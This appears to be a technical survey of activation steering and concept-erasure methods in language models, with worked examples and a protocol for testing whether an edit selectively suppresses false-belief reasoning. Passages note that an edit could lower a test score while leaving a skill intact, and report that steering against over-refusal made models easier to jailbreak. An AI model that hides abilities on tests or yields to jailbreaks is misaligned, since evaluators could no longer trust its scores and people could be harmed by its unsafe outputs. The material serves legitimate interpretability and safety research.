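where $I$ is the identity matrix. If nothing earlier in the model has written along $r$, then $r^\top x = 0$ and the first bracket is just $x$. The researcher gets the same result by leaving the stream alone and replacing the matrix with

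$$W' = W - rr^\top W.$$

In two dimensions with $r = (1,0)$, this sets the top row of $W$ to zero:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $z = (1,1)$, the original component adds $(3,3)$ to the stream and the edited one adds $(0,3)$. The edited component can no longer write to the first coordinate, whatever its input.

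For the argument to hold at every layer, the researcher has to edit everything that writes to the stream: the token and position embeddings, the attention and MLP output matrices, and any constant terms. The edited model behaves exactly like the original with ablation at all layers and tokens. Editing only one layer's matrices leaves whatever earlier layers wrote along $r$ in the stream, whereas ablating at that layer removes it.

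Subtraction has a simpler permanent form. If a component's output is $Wz + b$, where $b$ is a constant vector called a bias, then

$$Wz + b - m\,v = Wz + (b - m\,v).$$

*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a steering vector as a change to the bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that a weight matrix can't supply a constant offset, because its output depends on its input. A model without biases would need them added. A bias also applies at every token, so it can't reproduce an edit that begins only after the prompt.

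Constant offsets can have large effects. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and left the original weights unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when they trained all the weights. Part of the gain may come from the answer format, because they rewarded only correct answers inside a specified box. They conclude that the vectors mostly strengthen skills the model already has. If so, an offset in the opposite direction could lower a test score by leaving a skill intact but unused.

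Permanent edits can be more flexible than these two. *WAQS* (2026) uses a probe whose score is a quadratic function of the activation. Steering along the score's gradient amounts to a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so the edit can be built into the weights even though its direction varies with the input. *Steer2Edit* (2026) computes separate vectors for the attention and MLP outputs of each layer and uses them to edit selected weight components.

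### Which layers and which tokens

Arditi and colleagues added vectors at one layer but ablated at all of them. The difference makes sense because subtractions accumulate, so subtracting $v$ at ten layers removes $10v$ from the running total. Once an ablation has set the component along $r$ to zero, a second ablation changes nothing unless a layer has written along $r$ in the meantime.

Ablating a direction everywhere helps because later layers may otherwise restore the component. But a direction from one layer may represent something else at another, so the edit could remove unrelated information. Marshall and colleagues edited the whole residual stream at a single layer near the middle, so no information could bypass the edit there. When the layer was badly chosen, the edit did nothing or made the model produce nonsense. *COSMIC* (2025), which looks for refusal directions, covers both linear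 edits across many layers and an affine edit at one.

Which tokens are edited probably matters more for a capability than for a disposition. Panickssery and colleagues left the prompt unedited, which suits a trait that shows in the wording of a reply. But in a false-belief question, the model may work out what the character believes while it reads the story. If the edit starts after the prompt, attention heads can still retrieve that result from earlier tokens. The edit would also come too late to change a one-word answer, because the model predicts the first new token from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Editing every token avoids both problems but also disturbs how the model reads every other prompt.

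### Editing only when the concept is present

A conditional edit can spare unrelated prompts. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, propose a method known as DSAS, which separates the decision of when to steer from the choice of edit. It needs examples of the unwanted behaviour and a control set of inputs that should stay as they are. At each layer, a probe learns to distinguish the two and gives every token a score $g(h)$ between 0 and 1. If $T(h)$ is the activation after the full edit, the model continues with

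$$h' = \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

Suppose the probe gives the false-belief question from the earlier example a score of 0.9 and the weather report 0.1. Subtracting $(3,0)$ multiplied by the score moves the question to $(2.3, 2)$ and the weather report to $(0.7, 2)$. The unconditional edit would move the weather report to $(-2,2)$. The researchers trained each probe on activations averaged over a whole text because they had no labels showing which tokens made a text undesirable. An older method, CAST, makes a yes-or-no decision based on whether an activation is similar enough to a chosen direction.

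These methods are harder to apply to a capability. A probe for false-belief questions could rely on the topic, such as people moving objects while somebody is away. The edit would then switch off for mathematics, so mathematics scores would stay high even if the edit was very destructive. It might also switch off when a negotiation or a coding request required the same inference. A fair test has to include social reasoning in unfamiliar forms and unrelated questions that resemble false-belief stories.

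### Editing selected dimensions

When a conditional method steers, it normally changes every coordinate of the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two filters that leave some coordinates unchanged. The first limits steering to coordinates that reliably distinguish examples with the unwanted concept from examples without it. The second checks each token and steers a coordinate only if its current value is more likely in examples with the concept than in those without it. It checks this by fitting a bell curve to the coordinate's values in each group and comparing the two curves' heights at the current value.

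The researchers tested the filters on toxic text and compared methods under the same limits on side effects. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The probability of the right answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, could fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic continuations from Gemma-3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.48%. The token-by-token filter accounted for most of this further reduction, since adding it without the other filter reduced the share to 1.26%. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the toxic share fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS alone and to 2.32% with both filters added.

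Under the same limit on side effects, the filters were much less effective at removing a topic than at removing toxicity. The researchers tried to stop the models from mentioning seven concepts, including football, babies and churches. With both filters, the models still mentioned them at 49% to 61% of the original rate, depending on the model and the conditional method. Avoiding a topic is also a simpler goal than losing the ability to reason about it.

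### Editing selected attention heads

Editing only a few attention heads is another way to limit the damage. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of words associated with the property, such as "hate" and "idiot" for toxicity. Each word has a direction in the unembedding matrix that raises its score in the output. The method selects heads whose outputs are unusually well described by a few of these directions, then restricts each head's steering vector to such directions. It edits at most 5.1% of the heads.

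Tallini and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy. In eight of the nine combinations of model and property, the narrow edit suppressed the property more than ordinary difference-in-means steering did at every layer. In Mistral 7B, ordinary steering cut the toxicity rate from 23.7% to 6.0%, and the narrow edit cut it to 2.0%. The share of positive film reviews fell from 63.0% to 25.4% with ordinary steering and to 0.9% with the narrow edit, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 62.4%. Most of the gain came from selecting heads, and restricting the vector within them mainly protected MMLU scores. In the same eight combinations, the method also beat a version that used probes to choose heads. The researchers attribute this to probes finding heads that carry information about a property, while their own criterion finds heads that write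 it strongly.

The narrow edit reduced fluency. In the film-review test, it raised perplexity from 6.8 to 11.6, compared with 6.9 for ordinary steering. The edit changes only a few heads, but it changes them a lot. In the Mistral toxicity test, the researchers multiplied the vectors in the selected heads by about 24 to match the total size of the ordinary edit. They also allowed perplexity to double when choosing the strength, a far looser limit than the 5% in GAPS, so the suppression figures are not comparable with those in GAPS.

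Relying on a word list is a more basic obstacle for social reasoning. Tallini and colleagues say that their method applies only where the property shows in the choice of words. The answer to one false-belief question is "bowl" and to the next "drawer", and the same words can correctly answer questions about where objects really are.

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose heads without a word list, by testing how each one affects the model's response. For example, they might give the model a request for prose but replace one head's output with its output on a request for verse. They then measure how much more likely a verse response becomes relative to a prose one. After repeating this for every head, they steer those with the largest effects. A faster version estimates all the effects from gradients instead of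 replacing outputs one head at a time.

The experiments covered refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it full marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by causal effect, 34% with heads chosen with probes and 27% with random heads. These averages include many settings that no one would use in practice. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task.

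Choosing heads was not always necessary. In Qwen 14B, steering every head produced verse in 94% of cases at a strength of 1 and in all cases at 2. At a strength of 5, success fell to 4%, while steering half the heads succeeded 84% of the time. Steering fewer heads was less sensitive to the choice of strength, but its highest success rate was no better. Success was less consistent on new datasets, at 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

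All three tasks measured how well the chosen heads could produce a new response, but a model may depend on different heads for an ability. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads by setting each one's output to zero, which comes closer to testing dependence. Steering the heads selected this way succeeded only 26% of the time on average, but that score measures how often steering induced a response, so it doesn't show how well the ranking would work for suppression. To test suppression on false-belief questions, a researcher would have to disable the selected heads together and check whether the model can still answer.

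## Erasing a concept from the activations

Directional ablation removes a direction the researcher has already computed. Linear concept erasure instead uses a label on each input, such as whether a story contains a false belief, and edits the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the label from them. A transformer's later layers can do much more than a linear classifier, so they may still recover it.

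An example with two numbers per activation shows how the main methods differ. Half of the inputs have the label $z = 1$ and half have $z = -1$. The activations average zero, and their covariance matrix and their covariance with the label are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates tend to rise together, but only the first covaries with the label. Activations average $(1,0)$ for inputs labelled 1 and $(-1,0)$ for inputs labelled −1. Each method is a rule for editing an activation such as $(3,1)$.

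### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, removes a label by training a linear classifier to predict it and then ablating the direction of the classifier's weights. A new classifier can often still predict the label from what remains, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, using words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

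INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means. In the example, a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to $(1,-1)$. Projecting out this direction turns $(3,1)$ into $(2,2)$ and moves the class means to $(½,½)$ and $(-½,-½)$. The means still differ, so a second classifier can use the direction $(1,1)$. Projecting out this direction too turns every activation into $(0,0)$, which erases the second coordinate even though it did not covary with the label.

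A single projection along the difference in means avoids most of this waste. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared this method, which they call mean projection, with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word embeddings. Mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on one test of biased associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the researchers doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias.

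### When linear erasure is complete

An erasure succeeds if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

If all classes have the same mean activation and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so equal means give every class the same average output. By Jensen's inequality, always guessing that average gives an expected loss no higher than the predictor's. Conversely, if the means differ, a predictor can improve on the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the difference between them.

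The theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the value 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, while the other has −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to make the same prediction for every input. But guessing the class from the sign of the value is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal.

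### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Many edits make the class means equal, including mean projection. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, with a constant offset allowed, that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a label with two values, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}s}\;s,$$

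where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The fraction measures the label's signal in the way a least-squares classifier would, correcting for the covariance between coordinates. The edit then moves the activation along $s$, which is parallel to the difference-in-means vector. LEACE thus uses the better direction for reading to decide how far to move each activation, and the difference in means to decide where to move it.

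In the example, $s^\top\Sigma^{-1} = (½,-½)$ and $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s = ½$. For the activation $(3,1)$, the numerator is $3/2 - 1/2 = 1$ and the fraction is 2, so LEACE subtracts $2\,(1,0)$ and gives $(1,1)$.

| Edit | Result for (3, 1) | Class means equal afterwards? | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (2, 2) | No | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | Yes | 4 |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | Yes | 3 |
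| LEACE | (1, 1) | Yes | 2 |

Mean projection sets the first coordinate to 0, whereas LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate. The slope of that prediction is the covariance of the two coordinates divided by the variance of the second, or $1/1 = 1$. A second coordinate of 1 therefore predicts a first coordinate of 1. The prediction carries no linear information about the label, because the second coordinate does not covary with the label.

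Both edits leave the same information, the value of the second coordinate, so a newly trained classifier could do equally well with either. The difference matters because the model's later layers have already been trained on activations in which the two coordinates rise together. This remains true after LEACE but not after mean projection.

LEACE has two practical weaknesses. First, it can lengthen activations. Belrose and colleagues found that at certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. They solved this by blending LEACE with a plain projection whenever the total variance would increase. Second, the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) fitted LEACE on 120 activations at a time for seven persona traits, such as sycophancy, in three language models. They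 then trained new probes and tested them on held-out questions. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.893 to 0.663. Removing a random direction left it at 0.893, so LEACE removed much of the signal, but far from all of it.

### Information that linear classifiers miss

A concept can also remain in a form that no linear classifier detects. After INLP reduced linear accuracy on the word embeddings to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the same embeddings, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's MLPs are networks of this kind.

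A model could easily represent false beliefs in a form that LEACE cannot erase. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if the keys are in the bowl and −1 if they are in the drawer, and the second is 1 if Tom thinks they are in the bowl and −1 if he thinks they are in the drawer. His belief is false when the coordinates differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the false-belief activations $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ average to $(0,0)$, and so do the true-belief activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The class means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and an MLP could still identify every false belief by comparing the two coordinates.

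The two groups in this example differ in how their coordinates covary. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) introduces QLEACE, an eraser that equalizes the covariances of all classes as well as their means. It defeats classifiers that use squares and products of coordinates, but it has to transform each class differently, which can leave traces of the class in more complicated statistics.

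This happened when researchers trained image classifiers on edited pictures. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly, as intended. Two more advanced architectures also learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, but then their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited pictures, which the researchers call backfiring. Using QLEACE in a running language model would also require the correct label for every new input. A variant that applies the same transformation to all classes avoids both problems but leaves some of the information that QLEACE removes.

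Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) take a different approach to nonlinear erasure in *MANCE*. Their premise is that natural activations occupy only a small, structured part of the space, so an edit should damage other concepts less if it stays near that part. The method repeats three steps:

1. A small neural network predicts the concept from each activation. Its gradient gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
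2. The method finds the nearest natural activations and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
3. It reduces the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving the activation by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

The network has to be retrained regularly, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. The best version of MANCE first applies LEACE and a projection that reduces differences in covariance. Across 119 settings, including activations from 13 language models, it erased concepts better than the strongest earlier method under the same limits on damage to other concepts. Both erasure and damage were measured with probes, so the results show what information remains in the activations but not how a language model would behave with them.

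### Damage to correlated concepts

Erasing one label can also remove another that correlates with it. He et al. proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a researcher wants to erase information about whether a text involves a false belief, but keep information about whether it is about people. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of false-belief texts that are about people, and $\pi_0$ the same share among other texts. Let $m_1$ be the mean activation after the edit for texts about people, and $m_0$ the mean for texts about other things.

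If the edit equalises the means of false-belief and other texts within each of these two groups, the difference between them over the whole dataset is

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

Complete erasure over the whole dataset requires this to be zero. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and then no linear classifier can tell texts about people from other texts. The researcher must either lose that distinction or leave false beliefs linearly readable within at least one group.

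He and colleagues observed the conflict in embeddings of chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube but preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the tube within each diagnosis group recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance, and the tube was not much easier to detect than after LEACE. Fitting this edit requires labels for both the tube and the diagnosis on every example.

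The damage can also be small. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. Although gender and profession were correlated, a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Balancing the data so that $\pi_1 = \pi_0$ removes the conflict, but researchers can balance only the concepts they have thought to label.

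### Later layers can rebuild what an edit removed

Even if an erasure is complete at one layer, the next layer may compute the concept again. The clearest measurement of this comes from an astronomy transformer rather than a language model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tested AION-1, which processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They applied LEACE to the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks.

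The erasure lowered a linear probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation it could predict, from 0.903 to 0. After the attention step of the next block, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The information may have survived because the researchers had fitted the edit to an average over all the tokens, so individual tokens could still contain it.

Erasing a concept can harm later computations even if the model rebuilds the concept and it becomes fully readable again. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the model to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. The erasure lowered the probes' $R^2$ from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011.

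Language models can also rebuild an erased concept, because attention heads can copy information from tokens that the edit missed. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits in order from the first layer to the last, each on activations produced with the earlier edits in place. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

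### Cases where erasure changed behaviour

Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of several language models. They measured the effect in bits per byte, where a higher score means worse text prediction. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Replacing LEACE with a plain projection at every layer raised the score to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by predicting each token from its overall frequency. Using only the plain projection would therefore have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech.

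LEACE itself may have had the same problem in another model, Pythia 6.9B. The edit raised its loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should still be able to use those frequencies, so the edit probably damaged other things as well.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the general method in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property from a model's activations and tested whether the model's performance on a task fell. In BERT, they found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the task depended on it. They used INLP for the erasure, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

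*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three erasers. The control for each was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after each erasure, with the random control in brackets.

| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
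|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

INLP caused the largest drops, but in the first two rows removing random directions did even more damage. INLP removed more than 750 directions in both cases, so the drop isn't evidence about grammar. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45, and the matching random edits had almost no effect.

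The researchers then added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited activations. Accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP. This suggests that the two more precise methods had removed little besides the labels. The losses were also concentrated where grammar matters most. When the researchers erased broad parts of speech with LEACE, accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell by 68 percentage points, while accuracy on verbs stayed the same.

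Kumon and Yanaka (2025) come closer to suppressing a capability in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese, or into logical formulas, and tested them on sentence structures missing from the training data. For example, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects in training, but the test included sentences like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase modifies the indirect object. The whole translation model got 47% of such sentences right, but they found a subnetwork within it that got 91% right.

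Erasing information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. To test whether the edit left other information intact, Kumon and Yanaka checked whether a probe on the edited activations could still translate individual content words, which requires no syntax. The probe's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. This shows that the information about words survived, but not that the model could still use it.

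These results also weaken the objection about nonlinear encoding, at least for syntax in small models. If the network had stored much usable syntax in nonlinear form, a linear edit would not have reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Narrower erasures had less effect. When the researchers removed only the syntax of phrases attached to indirect objects, the subnetwork still translated some of the sentences correctly, so it must have had another way to translate them.

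### Edits that leave everything readable

An edit can also change behaviour without erasing anything. Conceptor filters, which some researchers use for steering, are an example. To suppress a trait, a researcher measures how activations vary when the trait is present and shrinks the directions in which they vary most. If the variance along a direction is $\lambda$ and the setting $\alpha$ controls the filter's strength, the filter multiplies that direction by

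$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2\lambda}.$$

With $\alpha^2\lambda = 1$, for example, the filter halves the activation's distance from the average along that direction. A new classifier can compensate by doubling its weight along the same direction. Because the filter never multiplies a component by zero, it is invertible and loses no information. In Razdan and Balamurugan's experiments, newly trained probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering. Subtracting a fixed vector is invertible too, since adding the vector back restores the original activation.

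The model's own layers cannot compensate in this way unless someone retrains them, so an invertible edit may still suppress a behaviour, though the filter may not be responsible. Razdan and Balamurugan tested a version that also doubled every deviation from the average. This combined edit stretched the activations in every direction, by a factor of at least 1.66. Dropping the filter and keeping the doubling did not detectably change the average strength of the trait in the model's responses in any of 12 combinations of model and trait.

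### Choosing a label for a capability

All of these erasers need a label that differs between inputs. A capability such as inferring false beliefs is a property of the model and doesn't vary between inputs, so a researcher has to label something else that does and hope that the capability depends on it.

One option is to label whether a question requires reasoning about beliefs but, like a task contrast, this may capture only the topic.

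Another option is to label whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions about common misconceptions, each with a right or wrong answer appended. Erasing the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones reduced detection of correct answers to chance in all five models they tested. The detector therefore depended on that direction, but the models may not need it to produce correct answers. When the researchers steered Qwen2-7B strongly against the direction, its error rate rose only from 56% to 61%. The direction was almost perpendicular to the correctness direction from another dataset (a cosine of 0.08 in absolute value), so erasing one would barely affect the other.

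The most promising option is to label the information that the model has to infer. In the story about Tom's keys, this is where Tom thinks they are. Kumon and Yanaka did something similar in the syntax experiments. They erased information that translation depends on and did not need a label for the ability to translate.

As with an answer contrast, the stories must include both true and false beliefs. If all the beliefs were false and there were only two possible places, erasing where Tom thinks the keys are would also erase where they really are.

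The correct answer to the question is the place where the character believes the object is. The researcher would therefore have to erase that belief at the layers where the model computes it, rather than just before the answer, and keep later layers from rebuilding it. Even then, the edit would be fitted to one kind of belief, and the model might still be able to infer what a buyer in a negotiation doesn't know about the price.

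## Measuring whether the suppression was selective

A fall in false-belief scores after an edit need not mean that the model has lost the ability. Ruling out other explanations takes five steps:

1. Write several target tests that require the same inference in different formats.
2. Choose protected tests. Some should be as close to the target as possible, and others should cover a wide range of abilities.
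3. Build control directions that disturb the model as much as the real edit does.
4. Choose the layer, the strength and any other settings on one set of questions, then freeze them.
5. Run every test on new questions. Compare the edited model with the unedited model, with the control edits, and with an unedited model that receives an instruction not to use the ability.

### Scoring selectivity

Raw falls in accuracy are hard to compare, because a model can score more by guessing on some tests than on others. A better measure is the share of its margin above chance that the model loses. If accuracy is $a$ before the edit and $a'$ after it, and guessing would score $c$, this share is

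$$L = \frac{a-a'}{a-c}.$$

Selectivity is how much more the edit lowers target tests than protected tests, compared with a control edit of equal size:

$$S = \big(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{protected}}\big) - \big(L_{\text{target}}^{\text{control}} - L_{\text{protected}}^{\text{control}}\big).$$

The following example uses invented numbers. The target test has two choices per question and the protected test has four, so guessing scores 50% and 25%. The control edit is the same size as the suppression edit but uses a random direction.

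| Edit | Target accuracy | Margin lost | Protected accuracy | Margin lost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | | 65% | | |
| Capability edit | 60% | 75% | 59% | 15% | 60 |
| Random direction | 84% | 15% | 60% | 12.5% | 2.5 |

The target score falls by 30 points from a margin of 40, a loss of 75%. As a share of the original 90%, the same fall would be a loss of only a third. The protected test loses 6 points from a margin of 40, or 15%. Selectivity is therefore $60 - 2.5 = 57.5$ points.

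The control also helps explain the side effects. The protected test score falls by 15%, and the random direction alone would lower it by 12.5%. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from disturbing the activations at all, and a gentler edit, such as one on fewer layers, might avoid much of it. If the random direction had barely lowered the score, the loss would have come from the capability direction itself, and reducing it would require better contrast pairs.

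A single score can hide a harmful edit. With the same control, losses of 95% on the target and 35% on the protected test would also give a score of 57.5. Researchers should report all four losses and decide in advance how large a protected loss they will accept.

The tests also need enough questions. With 200 questions per test, the 6-point fall on the protected test has a standard error of about 4.8 points if the scores before and after the edit are treated as independent, so the true change could be anything from a small gain to a fall of about 15 points. Comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after the edit usually narrows this range, but a small test can rarely show that an ability is intact.

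### The same inference in several formats

If a target test has the same format as the contrast pairs, the edit may affect the format instead of the ability. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors to new questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

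The vectors' effects mostly depended on the original letters rather than the meanings. With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. In one of five new arrangements, where A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still raised the original letter by 3.00 relative to its alternative, but shifted the model slightly away from the intended meaning, by 0.33. The letter had a larger effect than the meaning in all five. On a different set of moral judgments, however, the meaning mattered more than the letter, so researchers have to check each case.

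An edit against false-belief reasoning could lower a multiple-choice score by making the model avoid a particular answer letter. The target tests should include multiple-choice questions with the correct answer under different letters, unfinished sentences such as "Tom will look in the ...", and open questions that the model answers in its own words. At least one test should use a format that wasn't used to build the direction. It also helps to vary the situation, for example by asking about a buyer who has not heard that the price has changed. A selective edit should lower all these scores, and an average could hide one that stays high.

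### What a low score can mean

Suppose an edited model answers equal numbers of false-belief and true-belief stories, each with two places as possible answers. Several quite different ways of answering would produce similar scores.

| What the edited model does | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the character's belief | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always names the object's present place | 0% | 100% | 50% |
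| Always names the object's first place | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Works out the belief, then names the other place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writes text that the grader cannot read | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model's answers are readable but score reliably below 50% on the balanced set, the model is still tracking beliefs, because it needs that information to avoid the right place. The stories have to be balanced because a model that always reports reality would score 0% on false-belief stories without needing to track any beliefs. The formula for $L$ is misleading when scores fall below 50%. It counts a fall from 90% to 10% as a loss of 200%, but a loss of more than 100% is a sign that the ability has survived.

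The model that always reports reality is the hardest case to interpret. It fails every false-belief story and passes every true-belief one. The edit may have removed only belief tracking, or it may just have made the model favour the object's present place. The logits can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the unedited model's logit for the present place minus its logit for the first place is $+3$ in a true-belief story and $-3$ in the matching false-belief story. An edit that adds 4 in favour of the present place changes these values to $+7$ and $+1$. The model now names the present place in both stories, but its preference still changes by 6 depending on what the character saw. If the edit had removed the belief information, the two values would be about equal, for example $+3$ and $+3$. Researchers should therefore measure how much the logits depend on the character's knowledge,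 as well as which answer the model gives.

The same problem occurs with sycophancy. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models to stop them agreeing with users' mistakes. They tested 64 facts twice, once with a user who got the fact wrong and once with a user who got it right, and scored each model in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right, which suggests that the models had become more inclined to contradict people. If the tests had included only mistaken users, all four results would have looked like better judgment.

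Unreadable output can cause a different error, in which a grader mistakes a formatting problem for a missing ability. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K even without steering. The model often reached the correct answer but did not follow the formatting instructions the grader relied on. Steering can introduce the same problem in other models. Researchers should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones and also compare the probabilities of the possible answers.

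### Choosing the protected tests

General benchmarks are the easiest way to test whether other capabilities were preserved, but they often measure abilities only distantly related to the suppressed one. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity that steering should have. General specificity means that it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related properties, and robust specificity means that it still does so on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

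Goyal and Daumé applied this framework to models that refuse too much, for example by rejecting a request for help making a prop knife for a play. They wanted the models to answer such harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safeguards.

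Most methods made the models answer more harmless requests. Steering caused no significant loss of fluency, knowledge or mathematical ability, except for one trained steering vector that damaged Qwen-7B. Safety on ordinary harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. But when a jailbreak preceded the harmful requests, safety fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference in means lowered safety from 55% to 27% with jailbreaks, but by only 4 points without them. Safety fell even though the data for the vectors included refusals of harmful requests. Testing only general abilities and ordinary harmful requests would have missed the main side effect.

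If an edit targets false-belief reasoning, the most closely related tests that the model should still pass are true-belief stories, false-photograph stories and questions about where an object is. Python questions about copied lists are a little less closely related. Tests of recognising emotions and irony would show whether other parts of social reasoning survive, and tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and ordinary writing would check for broader damage. Researchers should also use unfamiliar scenarios in some of the closely related tests, because a model might still pass standard false-photograph stories but fail to notice that an old map is out of date.

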